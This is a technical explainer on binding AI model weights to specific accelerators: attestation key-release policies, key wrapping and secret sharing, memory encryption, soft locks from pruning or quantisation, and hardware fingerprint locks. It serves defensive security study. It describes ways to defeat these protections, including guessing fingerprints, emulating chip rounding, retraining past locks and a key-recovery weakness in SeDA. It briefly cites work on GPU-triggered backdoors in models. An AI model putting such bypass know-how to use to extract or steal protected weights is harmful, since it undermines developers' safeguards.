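### How could a developer narrow the policy to its own chips?

The GPU's fused key plays no part in encrypting the weights. It only helps to prove that the GPU is genuine. What binds the weights is the developer's rule for releasing their key K, which in its usual form has four conditions. The developer releases K to a machine m only if

genuine(m) and not revoked(m) and firmware(m) ∈ F and software(m) ∈ S,

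where F is the set of approved firmware and driver versions and S is the set of approved virtual machines. Every correctly configured H100 in the world could satisfy this rule. To bind the weights to its own chips, the developer needs a fifth condition:

identity(m) ∈ L,

where L is a list of those chips. The necessary information already exists, because every GPU has its own device identity certificate. The developer would have to record the certificates when the GPUs arrive and make its key server compare them. The standard checks don't include this comparison.

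The condition on software is just as important. NVIDIA's reference values cover the GPU's firmware and driver, and a thief can run the same versions of both as an honest customer. If the key server did not check the CPU's evidence about the virtual machine, a thief with a genuine GPU could pass attestation, receive the key and run a program that writes the decrypted weights to disk.

A list also reduces the developer's dependence on NVIDIA. Anyone who stole NVIDIA's certificate-signing key could certify an imitation GPU, perhaps one that exists only as software, and it would pass as genuine. But the imitation's public key would not be on the developer's list.

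Releasing the key through a server, rather than storing a wrapped key next to the weights, lets the developer cut off access later, because the virtual machine loses the key whenever it shuts down and has to request it again. But NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, so a machine removed from the list keeps working until somebody restarts it. NVIDIA's newest platform, Vera Rubin, also supports attestation with stored results for customers without an outside connection. Stored results can't reflect later revocations, so the developer gives up some control to let these customers work offline.

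### What does each generation protect?

The GPUs that share a large model constantly exchange intermediate results and sometimes weights. Even if each GPU is protected, someone who can tap the links between them may be able to record this data. NVIDIA has closed this gap in stages.

| System | GPUs in one protected group | CPU–GPU traffic | GPU–GPU traffic | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | 1 | encrypted | none | not encrypted, inside the chip package |
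| Hopper, eight-GPU mode | 8 | encrypted | not encrypted | not encrypted, inside the chip package |
| Blackwell B200 and B300 | up to 8 | encrypted | encrypted | no encryption listed, inside the chip package |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | 1 in August 2025 | encrypted | none | encrypted, outside the chip package |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | encrypted | encrypted | no encryption listed, inside the chip package |

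The software has sometimes lagged behind the hardware. Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper of August 2025 describes eight Blackwell GPUs in one protected group. Traffic between them is encrypted over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. But in release notes from the same month, NVIDIA (2025) allowed only one B200 per confidential virtual machine and called the limit temporary. NVIDIA's later post on the B300 lists groups of up to eight GPUs for both the B200 and the B300.

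The August 2025 software also ruled out GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory without going through the CPU. Developers use it to connect servers for large training runs. Without it, data took a longer route between servers, so binding weights during training across thousands of GPUs was much less practical than binding them during inference on a single server.

Vera Rubin NVL72 is a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA announced it at the CES trade show in 2026, according to VentureBeat. The system encrypts the links between CPUs and GPUs, among the GPUs, and to other devices such as network cards, and it treats the whole rack as one TEE. A terabyte of model weights could fit comfortably inside that TEE.

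NVIDIA writes that many of today's largest AI deployments run on the previous rack, the Blackwell version of NVL72. That rack uses NVIDIA's own Grace CPU, and NVIDIA's comparison of Grace with its successor, Vera, lists confidential computing as "NA" for Grace and "supported" for Vera. Nertney and Mandakolathur also say that an Intel or AMD processor is required. If these documents are right, many of the largest installations have GPUs with the necessary circuits but a CPU that cannot host the confidential virtual machine.

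Even on suitable hardware, the protection starts only after the operator has switched it on and reset the GPU. Product documents can show only that a data centre could bind weights, not that an AI laboratory does. A laboratory that owns its buildings and employs its own administrators may see less need for binding than one that rents.

### The cost in speed

NVIDIA advertises confidential computing at up to 98% of normal inference performance. In its own tests, performance was still good but reached 98% in only two of the 14 combinations of input length and number of simultaneous requests. The tests ran Qwen 3.5, a language model with 397 billion weights, on a B300 system with between 4 and 256 requests at once. For inputs and outputs of 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text) each, throughput fell by 2.0% to 7.5%, averaging about 5%. For inputs of 8,192 tokens, it fell by 1.0% to 3.6%, averaging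 about 3%.

The arithmetic inside the GPU is as fast as before, because it uses decrypted weights in the GPU's own memory. The slowdown comes from the connection to the CPU. Each time the CPU sends the GPU a piece of work, the two have to encrypt and check the message, which takes about the same time whether the work is large or small. Longer inputs give the GPU more to do per message, so the delay is a smaller share of the total time. To reduce the number of messages, NVIDIA recommends software that bundles many small steps into one command.

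With a 5% loss, the owner of 1,000 GPUs would lose the equivalent of 50 GPUs, a significant expense but small compared with the value of the weights. The figures come from the manufacturer and cover only the steady running of a model, not its training or the time a user waits for the first token. For Vera Rubin, NVIDIA promises "near-unencrypted performance" in *Confidential AI Solutions* but doesn't give a number.

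### One encrypted file for a thousand chips

Suppose a developer wants to run a model with 1 terabyte of weights on 1,000 chips. If each chip had its own encrypted copy, the copies would take up 1 petabyte, and the developer would have to produce and distribute another petabyte for every new version.

Key wrapping reduces this to one encrypted file of 1 terabyte and 1,000 wrapped keys. With RSA, which *Tessera* uses, a wrapped key is 256 or 512 bytes, depending on the RSA key's size, so all 1,000 fit into about half a megabyte. A new version needs one new encrypted file and, if the developer also changes K, another half megabyte of wrapped keys.

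In NVIDIA's system, the developer needs even fewer wrapped keys, because K goes to the virtual machine rather than to each GPU. With one virtual machine per eight-GPU server, 125 wrapped keys are enough for 1,000 GPUs. But the developer can't prepare them once and store them, because the GPU's fused key is a signing key and the keys that protect its traffic change with every session. The key server has to wrap K again each time a virtual machine starts.

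Adding a chip to the fleet takes only one more wrapped key. Removing one can be harder. If K never left the protected memory, the developer can stop releasing it to that machine. If K may have leaked, the developer has to choose a new key, encrypt the terabyte again and wrap the new key for the remaining machines. This is no great burden, since generating the keystream takes little more than a minute at the speed *Tessera* reports for a laptop processor. But it doesn't help with copies that a thief has already made, because the old key still decrypts the old file on any machine.

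If all machines share one key, a single compromised machine endangers all the weights everywhere. The developer could encrypt different parts of the model under different keys and give each machine only the parts it needs. This helps when a model is spread over several servers, but not when one virtual machine loads the whole model for eight GPUs.

### Replacement chips and backup keys

Chips in a large cluster fail regularly, and technicians replace them. NVIDIA builds the Vera Rubin rack so that technicians can replace a tray of processors while the others keep running. The company warns that even brief interruptions reduce the useful work done when a job spans thousands of GPUs.

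Strict binding to listed chips has to allow for this. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5% of chips fail each year, independently of one another. Of 1,000 chips, about 50 would then need replacing, or roughly one a week. A server that needs all eight of its GPUs would lose at least one within the year with probability

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34.

For a rack of 72 GPUs, the probability is 1 − 0.95⁷² ≈ 0.98. If no new chip could join the list, a third of the servers and nearly all the racks would be incomplete after a year.

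The developer could buy spare chips in advance and put them on the list, but each spare is another authorised chip that somebody could steal, possibly from a storeroom with weaker security than the data centre. Alternatively, the developer could add chips only when it needs them. Somebody must then have the authority to change the list, and an attacker who gains that authority can defeat the binding by adding their own chip. Requiring two employees to approve each change would make abuse harder but slow repairs.

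A broken GPU loses the weights in its memory when the power goes off, but it keeps its fused identity. If a workshop repairs it, it can pass attestation as before, so the developer should remove it from the list before it leaves the building.

The developer also needs a backup of K. Otherwise, a fire or a software error in the key server could make a model that cost billions of dollars permanently unreadable. But anyone who has the backup and the encrypted file can decrypt the weights without an authorised chip, which defeats the binding.

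Secret sharing reduces this danger by splitting the key among several people so that no one of them can use it alone. For a scheme in which any two people can recover the key, the developer hides it in a straight line, again working with remainders. Suppose the key is 7 and the developer picks the random slope 3, so that

f(x) = 7 + 3x mod 11.

The first person receives f(1) = 10, the second f(2) = 2 and the third f(3) = 5. Two points determine a line, so the first and third people can together find the slope, 3, and then the key, 10 − 3 = 7. One point alone reveals nothing about the key, because for every possible key there is a line through that point. Real keys need a much larger number than 11. To require three people, a developer uses a parabola instead of a line. Secret sharing still leaves a way around the chips, but an attacker has to corrupt or rob several people to use it.

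The same applies to unencrypted weights left on the training cluster or in an archive. A thief will look for any such copy first, whether or not the accelerators bind weights.

### Attacks on the protected machine

Confidential computing is useful against a file-only attacker and against an administrator who controls the host's software, but its protection against someone who can touch the hardware is limited. Nertney and Mandakolathur include "basic physical attacks" among the threats that NVIDIA means to stop, but exclude "sophisticated physical attacks". Their example of a basic attack is an interposer, a device inserted between CPU and GPU, or between CPU and memory, to record the data passing through.

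Gu and colleagues give an example of an attack that falls outside the limit, in which someone opens the GPU's package and probes its internal connections or memory. They consider this difficult and likely to destroy the chip, since modern packages have many dense layers. That offers some reassurance to the owner of a few GPUs in a locked building, but a government that has seized a hundred could destroy most of them and still succeed, provided that the GPUs still hold the weights or can still obtain the key.

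The CPU may be the easier target. The virtual machine decrypts the weights before sending them to the GPU, so an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine doesn't need to attack the GPU. Gu and colleagues cite 12 papers on flaws in AMD's and Intel's protected virtual machines, six of them from 2025 or 2026, and note that the flaws require prompt updates to firmware and microcode, the processor's lowest layer of software. The developer's key server should therefore reject machines with old versions. This helps only with flaws that the manufacturer knows about and can fix with an update.

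An attacker who extracted a CPU's attestation key could sign false evidence that an unprotected machine is protected. A key server that accepts any genuine processor would then send that machine the key that decrypts the weights. Accepting only a list of known CPUs would leave the attacker fewer processors to target, but it would not help if the compromised processor was on the list. The developer would also need a way to detect key requests that come from two places but use the same processor's identity.

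Some designs remove the CPU from the trusted part of the system. *Securing Machine Learning Models During Edge Inference* (2026), a technical disclosure, proposes an accelerator that decrypts the model with its own internal secrets. The developer or user can exchange keys directly with the accelerator, and the host passes on encrypted data that it cannot read. Only the accelerator and its firmware have to be trustworthy. This would come closer to binding in the strict sense, because the key would go to the accelerator rather than to a virtual machine. The disclosure reports no measurements, and, like *Tessera*'s decryption circuit, the idea has not yet been proven in a product.

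### Why not encrypt the accelerator's memory as well?

Hopper GPUs keep weights unencrypted in memory, and NVIDIA's documents mention no encryption of this memory on B200, B300 or Vera Rubin. These chips use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips inside the same package as the processor, where an attacker can't easily attach a probe. On the RTX PRO 6000, the memory chips sit outside the package, and the GPU encrypts the traffic to them.

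Encrypting memory takes chip area, power and time. Mike Borza of the chip-design company Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that encryption adds at least a few clock cycles to each access, which adds up when a chip reads memory constantly. He also said that some designers leave out integrity protection, which detects tampering, because of its overhead, although security experts generally consider this risky.

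Integrity protection has a high overhead because the chip has to read extra data. For each block of data, the chip stores a message authentication code, a short checksum that nobody can compute without a secret key. An 8-byte code for every 64-byte block adds 12.5% to the memory traffic. An attacker could still replace a block and its code with an older pair that was once valid. To detect this, the chip also keeps a version number for each block, increases it with every write, and protects the version numbers with a further tree of codes.

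*SeDA* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several such schemes in a simulation of Google's first TPU running 13 neural networks. A scheme modelled on Intel's SGX, an earlier TEE for CPUs, slowed the chip by 22% with 64-byte blocks and 8.5% with 512-byte blocks. MGX, a scheme for accelerators that calculates the version numbers instead of storing them, slowed it by 10.9% and 4.3% at the same block sizes. The paper's own design, also called SeDA, slowed it by less than 1%.

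SeDA saves most of this time by using exclusive-or to combine the codes of all the blocks in a network layer into one. A neural network reads its memory in a predictable order, so the chip can check a whole layer at once. The order of the codes doesn't affect the result of an exclusive-or, so an attacker could normally rearrange the blocks unnoticed. SeDA prevents this by including each block's position in its code.

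The encryption in SeDA is more doubtful. One run of AES yields 16 bytes of keystream, so earlier designs use four AES circuits for a 64-byte block. SeDA uses one circuit and combines its output with a different round key (one of a series of internal keys that AES derives from the main key) for each 16 bytes of the block. In a network with many zero weights, two neighbouring 16-byte pieces can easily both contain only zeros. An attacker who combines their encrypted versions then cancels out the AES output and is left with the exclusive-or of two successive round keys. With a 128-bit key, that is enough to calculate the main key and decrypt everything. Unless the published formula leaves out a step, a manufacturer should use several ordinary AES circuits instead. The chip would need more area and power but keep most of SeDA's gain in speed, which Xuan and colleagues attribute mainly to the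 more efficient integrity checks.

The simulated results may also be a poor guide to current accelerators. The simulated TPU reads its memory at 20 gigabytes per second, whereas NVIDIA lists 22 terabytes per second for a Rubin GPU, 1,100 times as much. An AES circuit that produces 16 bytes per cycle at 1 gigahertz delivers 16 gigabytes per second, so the TPU would need two such circuits and a Rubin GPU almost 1,400. Weights are easier to protect than working data, however, because inference does not overwrite them and their version numbers therefore never change. A manufacturer that wanted only to keep the weights secret could omit much of the machinery that slows down the other schemes.

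## Can a model be locked to a type of chip?

Accelerator designs differ in which number formats they support, how long they take to perform an operation and how they round. A developer can use these differences to lock a model to a type of chip without a stored key or a PUF. Clifford and colleagues tested two soft locks and several hard locks of this kind. Other researchers have since measured the differences between chip types much more precisely, and their results mostly make the hard locks look weaker.

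### Training a model to fail when someone shrinks it

Both soft locks use methods that make a network smaller and faster. Pruning sets the smallest weights to zero, which saves time on chips whose circuits can skip zeros. Five of the ten accelerators that Clifford and colleagues compared have such circuits, including NVIDIA's A100 and H100 and AMD's MI300. Quantisation stores the weights in a coarser number format, which saves time on chips that support it. Only two of the ten support 4-bit integers.

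To create the lock, the developer takes a finished model and trains it further to minimise

L_lock = L(f_a(x), y) + λ(ε − L(f_u(x), y))².

Here f_a(x) is the network's output for the input x in the authorised configuration (for example, unpruned), and f_u(x) is the output of the same weights in an unauthorised configuration (for example, with a quarter of them set to zero). The correct answer is y, and L is cross-entropy, a standard measure of error that equals −ln q when the network gives the correct answer probability q. The first term is small when the network is accurate in the authorised configuration, and the second is smallest when the error in the unauthorised configuration reaches a target ε. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms.

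Clifford and colleagues used ε = 5 and λ = 1. A network that guesses among ten kinds of picture gives each a probability of 10%, so its error is −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3. The target error of 5 is considerably worse than guessing, as it corresponds to a probability of 0.7% for the correct answer. Suppose a network starts with an error of 0.1 when unpruned and 0.2 when pruned. Then L_lock = 0.1 + (5 − 0.2)² ≈ 23.1. If training raises the pruned error to 4.5 and leaves the other unchanged, L_lock falls to 0.1 + 0.5² = 0.35. Without a fixed target, training could keep raising the unauthorised error indefinitely without preserving the authorised accuracy.

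The researchers trained image networks this way for 25 epochs (passes through the training data) and language networks for three. Runs averaged about one GPU-hour. In the pruning experiments, the authorised configuration was always the unpruned network. The table gives some of the results. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small images in 10 and 100 categories, and CoLA tests whether a model can tell if English sentences are grammatical.

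| Network and task | Pruning the lock forbids | Locked model, unpruned | Locked model, pruned | Original model, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 5% | 89% | 22% | 93% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 25% | 93% | 10% | 93% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 93% | 10% | 87% |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-100 | 5% | 69% | 6% | 78% |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-100 | 25% | 78% | 1% | 77% |
| BERT, CoLA | 5% | 80% | 31% | 84% |
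| BERT, CoLA | 50% | 83% | 30% | 31% |

At 25% pruning, the lock works almost perfectly on ResNet18. The locked model keeps its 93% accuracy when unpruned and drops by 83 points, to the level of guessing, when pruned. Pruning alone can't explain the drop, because the original model loses no measurable accuracy at 25%. For BERT at 50%, the lock is unnecessary, because pruning ruins the original model just as badly.

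Locking against 5% pruning is harder, because the removed weights are so small that they hardly matter. In a larger image network, training made these weights bigger, so removing them did more damage. With the same approach, the smaller ResNet50 lost nine points of accuracy in the authorised configuration.

The results for number formats were mixed. A ResNet18 locked to a 16-bit floating-point format kept 90% accuracy in that format and fell to 18% in Int8, an 8-bit integer format. A network locked to the 32-bit format FP32 fell from 90% to 25% in 8-bit MiniFloat, a floating-point format. But the lock failed when it was meant to allow Int8 and block 8-bit MiniFloat. Accuracy in Int8 dropped from 88% to 47%, and accuracy in MiniFloat was only six points lower. Clifford and colleagues conclude that the two formats represent the weights too similarly for training to separate them. They simulated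 all the formats in FP32 and did not run them on different chips.

None of the successful experiments locks a model to a type of chip. In each, the authorised configuration is one that almost any accelerator can run. All ten accelerators in the comparison support FP16 (the usual 16-bit format) or a variant of it, and nine support FP32. A thief with an ordinary GPU can therefore run the locked file as it is, at full accuracy, and loses only the option of shrinking it. That loss would matter much less on a server than on a phone. To lock a model to a type of chip, the developer would have to authorise a rare format and ruin the model's accuracy in the common ones, but the only experiment that authorised a low-precision format was the one that failed.

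### How hard is it to remove a soft lock?

Even locking a model to a rare number format would probably only slow a thief down, because chips can emulate formats they don't support. For example, a 4-bit integer is a whole number from −8 to 7, which FP16 can represent exactly. The emulated model gives the right answers but runs more slowly.

Clifford and colleagues measured the slowdown from emulation with OPT-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion weights, on an NVIDIA A6000. Emulation took 1.9 times as long as native execution for both pruning and Int8. For a single matrix multiplication, it took 2.7 times as long for pruning and 3.5 times as long for Int8.

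The figure for pruning is probably too high. The researchers measured it with 99.5% of the weights set to zero, although their ResNets mostly became useless, or nearly so, at 75%. With half the weights at zero, a chip that skips them saves at most half the multiplications. The emulation also reset the forbidden weights to zero at every multiplication, but an attacker could do this once and save the result. In any case, doubling the computation would be a serious expense for a company that serves millions of customers, but hardly an obstacle to private use.

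An attacker who wants the speed of the forbidden configuration can retrain the model. For ResNets on CIFAR-100 with a lock against 50% pruning, about five epochs restored most of the accuracy. With locks against 5% and 25% pruning, the pruned model remained less accurate after retraining than the original model pruned by the same amount. BERT recovered about as quickly as an ordinary BERT learns the same task, so the attacker needs roughly one fine-tuning run and the data for it.

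The attacker may not need to retrain the model, because its accuracy falls mainly near the pruning level the developer chose. A model locked against 50% pruning might work well at a slightly different level. Clifford and colleagues therefore recommend locking against 5% if the developer doesn't know which level the attacker will use. In their tests on CIFAR-10, that lock also ruined the model at all the higher levels that would make it faster.

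Adding random noise to the weights takes even fewer resources, since it requires no data or training. This attack may work because the locked state depends on a delicate arrangement of the weights, which a small disturbance can destroy without removing the network's ordinary abilities. Noise restored much of the lost accuracy in some of the experiments and hardly any in others, so a developer would have to test each locked model against this attack before relying on the lock.

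### Fingerprints from clock cycles and rounding errors

The hard locks scramble the weights with a key that the authorised chip computes from its own behaviour. The developer distributes only the scrambled file, and the chip unscrambles it when loading the model. Clifford and colleagues also propose deriving a key from the values in SRAM at start-up, but note that the firmware lacks the necessary support.

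The clock fingerprint is the number of clock cycles a GPU takes to do a series of repeated additions. The program runs the additions many times and keeps the fastest result, which it prints as five hexadecimal digits (20 bits). An RTX 2080 Ti and an RTX 8000 both took 301,657 cycles, while an RTX 3090 and an RTX A6000 both took 309,338. The two cards in each pair use the same GPU design. Some older cards were less consistent, and the result for a GTX 1080 Ti could be any of 768 values.

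The second fingerprint comes from rounding. Computers store fractions and large numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in FP16. Adding the first two numbers gives 0, and adding 1 then gives 1. Starting with the last two instead gives −65,503, which FP16 rounds to −65,504, so adding 65,504 gives 0.

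Different chip designs add in different orders and with different precision. Badash and colleagues worked out how NVIDIA's matrix circuits add by feeding them carefully chosen numbers. In FP16, Ampere chips such as the A100 add eight products to the running total and then the next eight. Hopper chips such as the H100 add all 16 at once and keep one more bit. When the researchers added 1, −1 and 2⁻²⁵ on an Ampere chip, they got 0, because the circuit had already cut off the smallest number. Hopper should return 2⁻²⁵ because it keeps the extra bit. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* cites earlier measurements that show the same increase in precision, with 24 bits for NVIDIA's V100, 25 for the A100 and 26 for the H100.

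Clifford and colleagues turn such differences into a fingerprint by sending the same random input through three network layers in batches of different sizes. The outputs would be identical in exact arithmetic, but the software uses different routines for different batch sizes, which leads to tiny deviations. The program adds up the deviations for each batch and hashes the list of totals.

Both fingerprints normally identify a type of chip rather than an individual chip. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that different cards of the same model produced identical outputs, even when they came from different cloud providers.

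### Why should a wrong key give plausible weights?

The simplest way to scramble the weights is to hash the fingerprint and use the result as an AES key. This hides the weights completely but makes wrong guesses easy to recognise. Trained weights mostly lie close to zero, while decrypting with the wrong key gives random bits. In FP16, about half of all bit patterns are finite numbers of magnitude 1 or more, and one in 32 is infinite or not a number. An attacker can therefore reject a wrong key after looking at a few dozen weights, without running the network.

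An attacker couldn't feasibly guess a random 256-bit key, but a fingerprint has little entropy and the developer can't add more. Clifford and colleagues try to make each guess take more computation. If a wrong key also produces plausible weights, the attacker has to run the network on test data to check each guess.

One method is to shuffle the weights in an order determined by the fingerprint. A wrong guess produces the same numbers in a different wrong order, so an attacker can't use their overall distribution to tell whether a guess is right. Shuffling isn't full encryption, because anyone with the scrambled file can still see which values occur in the model. But guessing the fingerprint is much easier than trying out orders directly, which is hopeless because the number of possible orders for ten million weights has about 66 million digits.

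The other method, pre-transformed AES, changes the weights before encryption so that every bit pattern becomes about equally common. If the weights X follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the formula is

Y = ½[1 + erf((X − μ)/(σ√2))],

where erf is a standard function related to the bell curve. Y is the share of weights that are smaller than X, so it is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose μ = 0 and σ = 0.02. A weight of 0.02 becomes Y = 0.84, or 215 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the developer encrypts 215. With the right key, the chip gets 215 and converts it back to about 0.02. With a wrong key it might get 100, which converts to −0.006, a perfectly plausible weight.

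Real weights do not follow a bell curve exactly. A few are so large that their Y rounds to exactly 1, which converts back to infinity and makes the model unusable. Clifford and colleagues therefore count how often each value occurs and store the conversion as a table. For 16-bit weights, the table needs only 65,536 entries. It can stay unencrypted because it describes the distribution of the weights but not their positions.

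All three methods passed the basic test on a 16-bit ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. The model kept its original accuracy of 95.4% with the right fingerprint and dropped to 10% with a wrong one.

### How long does guessing take?

For this small model, Clifford and colleagues report that each guess takes 0.3 seconds of CPU time with plain AES, 2.7 seconds with shuffling and 1.3 seconds with pre-transformed AES. The clock fingerprint has at most 20 bits of entropy, which allows at most 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible values. The middle column of the table shows the time to try all of them, and the last column shows the time to try only ten.

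| Method | All 20-bit fingerprints | Ten known fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| Plain AES | 3.6 days | 3 seconds |
| Shuffling | 33 days | 27 seconds |
| Pre-transformed AES | 16 days | 13 seconds |

An attacker can also spread the work over many processors. With 1,000 processor cores, the longest of these searches would take 47 minutes.

The times also overstate how long the search would take. With plain AES, decrypting the whole model takes 0.3 seconds, but an attacker only has to decrypt a few dozen weights to reject a wrong key. That should take microseconds, so the full search might take seconds rather than days.

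Similar shortcuts probably exist for the other methods. Clifford and colleagues check that correct and incorrect weights have the same overall distribution. If the shuffle and the conversion table cover the whole model at once, as the description suggests, a wrong guess gives every layer the same distribution. In real networks, some layers have larger weights than others, so the attacker could test a guess by comparing weights sampled from several layers instead of running the network.

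Even at face value, the gain is modest. Testing a guess takes about four times as much computation with pre-transformed AES as with plain AES, equivalent to two extra bits of entropy. With shuffling, it takes nine times as much, or about three bits. Clifford and colleagues expect a greater benefit for larger models, because they think the computation needed to run a network usually grows faster than its number of weights. But multiplying one input vector by a weight matrix takes one multiplication per weight, so the computation needed to test a guess on a single input should grow roughly in proportion to the model's size. A developer could slow guessing more simply with a deliberately slow hash function, as password systems do.

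### How many fingerprints are there to guess?

The clock fingerprint is 20 bits long, which Clifford and colleagues present as an upper bound on its entropy. The actual entropy depends on how many different values real chips produce. In their longer list of tests, nearly 40 combinations of GPU and software gave only ten different values, or 3.3 bits. Adding every value from their shorter list, including the ranges for the inconsistent older cards, brings the total to about 800. These published values include the keys for models locked to these chips, and trying all of them takes 37 minutes with the slowest method.

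The rounding fingerprint has little entropy even though it is a 256-bit hash, because hashing doesn't add any. In the tests, 38 combinations of GPU and software gave 27 different fingerprints. Even with 200 relevant types of GPU and 100 combinations of software versions, which is probably a high estimate, there would be only 20,000 candidates, or about 14 bits. Trying them all would take seven hours with pre-transformed AES. An attacker who knows which GPU the model is for would only have to try the 100 software combinations.

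Clifford and colleagues suggest combining several fingerprints for more entropy. But clock cycles and rounding errors are a poor combination because both depend on the type of chip and its software. If there are 20,000 configurations of chip type and software, the two fingerprints together can produce at most 20,000 different keys, apart from the variation on inconsistent cards.

A property that varies between individual cards would help. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) tested one such fingerprint on 24 H200 cards, with 20 runs per card. Runs on the same card generally resembled each other more than runs on different cards, although some varied considerably. Such a fingerprint would need error correction before it could serve as a key, and it would bind the model to a single card.

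### Can an attacker obtain the fingerprint without the chip?

Locking a model to a type of chip does little good once attackers can compute that type's fingerprint on other hardware, even if the chips are hard to obtain. Attackers can now largely do this for fingerprints based on rounding errors.

Badash and colleagues wrote software that imitates the matrix circuits of three NVIDIA generations on an ordinary processor. In 100,000 random multiplications of small matrices, every bit of the results matched the real GPU's. Cankaya reproduced a complete pass through Qwen 3 4B, a language model with 36 main layers, and emulated the A100, the H100 and two other NVIDIA GPUs. His software also imitates the order in which NVIDIA's libraries add, and it uses tables of recorded results for functions such as exponentials.

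*Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) describes similar software, which its developers compared with real GPUs on 10 million random inputs and corrected until every bit agreed. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) extends the collection to AMD's accelerators from the MI100 to the MI300X. The work is meant to make computations reproducible and to help auditors check them, but it also means that once someone has examined a type of chip, anyone with the software can calculate how that chip rounds. To reproduce the fingerprint exactly, an attacker would also have to imitate the library routines that the fingerprint program calls, as Cankaya did for language models.

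An attacker with query access may even be able to find out which fingerprint to calculate. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (2024) used numerical deviations to tell GPUs apart. Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues showed in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) that a model's written answers can be enough to identify the GPU. For one yes-or-no question, the same model gave "no" a 62% probability on an A100 and "yes" a 56% probability on an H100 with different software. With about 100 well-chosen questions, they could tell every time whether the GPU was an A100, an H100 or an L4, as long as the model always gave its most likely answer. When the model chose its words more randomly, accuracy fell to between 58% and 78% on average, compared with 33% for guessing. The method requires test systems running the same model, so it works for openly available models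 but not for the large AI companies' proprietary services.

The rounding fingerprint can still help check which hardware somebody uses. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses it for this purpose, but acknowledges that it can't distinguish between GPUs of the same model and is "not a secure binding". The paper's claim that the deviations uniquely identify a GPU model is too strong, because the A40, the RTX A6000 and the RTX 3090 Ti shared a fingerprint in the tests by Clifford and colleagues when they ran the same software.

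### Could the network depend on the rounding directly?

If a network needed a certain chip's rounding errors to give correct answers, an attacker would have no key to guess. But these errors are much smaller than the disturbances networks normally tolerate. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a calculation whose exact result is 1 produces 0.99999994 on an A100 and 0.99999905 on an H100.

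Möller and colleagues tampered with a model so that it gave different answers to a few selected inputs on different GPUs, while behaving almost as before on other inputs. The effect became unreliable as the number of selected inputs grew, and a single step of further training mostly removed it. A useful lock would have to change the answers to nearly all inputs and survive retraining, so these results give little reason to expect one. Software that reproduces the intended chip's rounding would also defeat such a lock, though the model would run very slowly.

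### Driver and framework updates

Rounding errors and clock cycles depend on software as well as hardware, so a software update can lock out an authorised user. Clifford and colleagues tested the RTX A6000 with seven combinations of CUDA and PyTorch, a popular framework for neural networks, and obtained three different rounding fingerprints. Moving from PyTorch 2.0 to 2.1 with the same CUDA version changed the fingerprint, but moving from 2.1 to 2.2 did not. The clock fingerprint also changed, from 259,708 cycles on an H100 with an older combination to 292,988 with a newer one.

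Cankaya found that small firmware differences did not change a model's outputs, while major updates to the math libraries changed its internal values by 1% to 5%. An ordinary model still works after such a change, but a hard-locked model becomes useless if its fingerprint differs by a single bit.

If an update results in a wrong key, the user may not get an error message. With shuffling or pre-transformed AES, the developer has to leave out any check for a wrong key, because an attacker could use the check to test guesses without running the network. The model therefore loads normally, with plausible-looking weights, but gives random answers.

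Clifford and colleagues suggest building in some tolerance for small changes or relying on a separate security module. A developer could also ship the fingerprint program with its own fixed copy of the libraries, so that updates to the rest of the system don't affect it, although a new driver might still change the clock cycles. The developer could instead wrap the key separately for each approved combination of chip and software. Five types of chip and ten software versions would require 50 wrapped keys, but an attacker would then need to guess only one of the 50 valid fingerprints.

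## Can a network be made to compute correctly only with a chip's key?

A chip that decrypts a model has to keep ordinary, portable weights somewhere. A chip can instead apply its key during the computation, so that the weights in memory are of little use without the key. The idea comes from logic locking, in which chip designers add gates controlled by a secret key to a circuit so that it works only with the right key.

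### Flipping the signs of neurons

Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020), in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*, applied this idea in the Hardware Protected Neural Network (HPNN), which flips the signs of some units, or neurons, according to secret key bits. A protected neuron with two inputs and key bit K computes

z = (−1)^K (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b),

so K = 1 reverses the sign of its sum and K = 0 leaves it alone. The neuron then applies a function called ReLU, which passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

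Suppose K = 1 and training has produced w₁ = −0.5, w₂ = 0.3 and b = 0.1. For the input (2, 1), the sum in brackets is −0.6. An authorised chip flips its sign, so the neuron outputs 0.6. An ordinary chip leaves it at −0.6, so the neuron outputs 0. For the input (0, 2), the sum is 0.7, so the neuron outputs 0 on the authorised chip and 0.7 on the ordinary one. The ordinary chip gives the wrong output whenever the sum is not zero.

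After training with the flips in place, the developer can publish the weights. Without the key, accuracy dropped by between 73.22% and 80.17%, depending on the network and task.

The network doesn't have to be trained with the key. Since −(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b) equals (−w₁)x₁ + (−w₂)x₂ + (−b), a developer could take a finished network and reverse the signs of the weights and bias of every neuron with K = 1. Locking a network this way takes little computation, but the key also hides little. An attacker with the file knows the size of every weight and lacks only whether each protected neuron's signs were reversed.

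*Deep-Lock* (Alam, Saha and colleagues, 2020), later published in extended form as NN-Lock, encrypts every weight and decrypts it again for each query, so the unlocked model never stays in memory. Each weight w has its own key k, and the file contains S(w ⊕ k), where S is the S-box of AES, a fixed table that replaces each byte with another. An image classifier kept its 77.78% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the right key and averaged 9.97% with wrong keys, about the level of random guessing.

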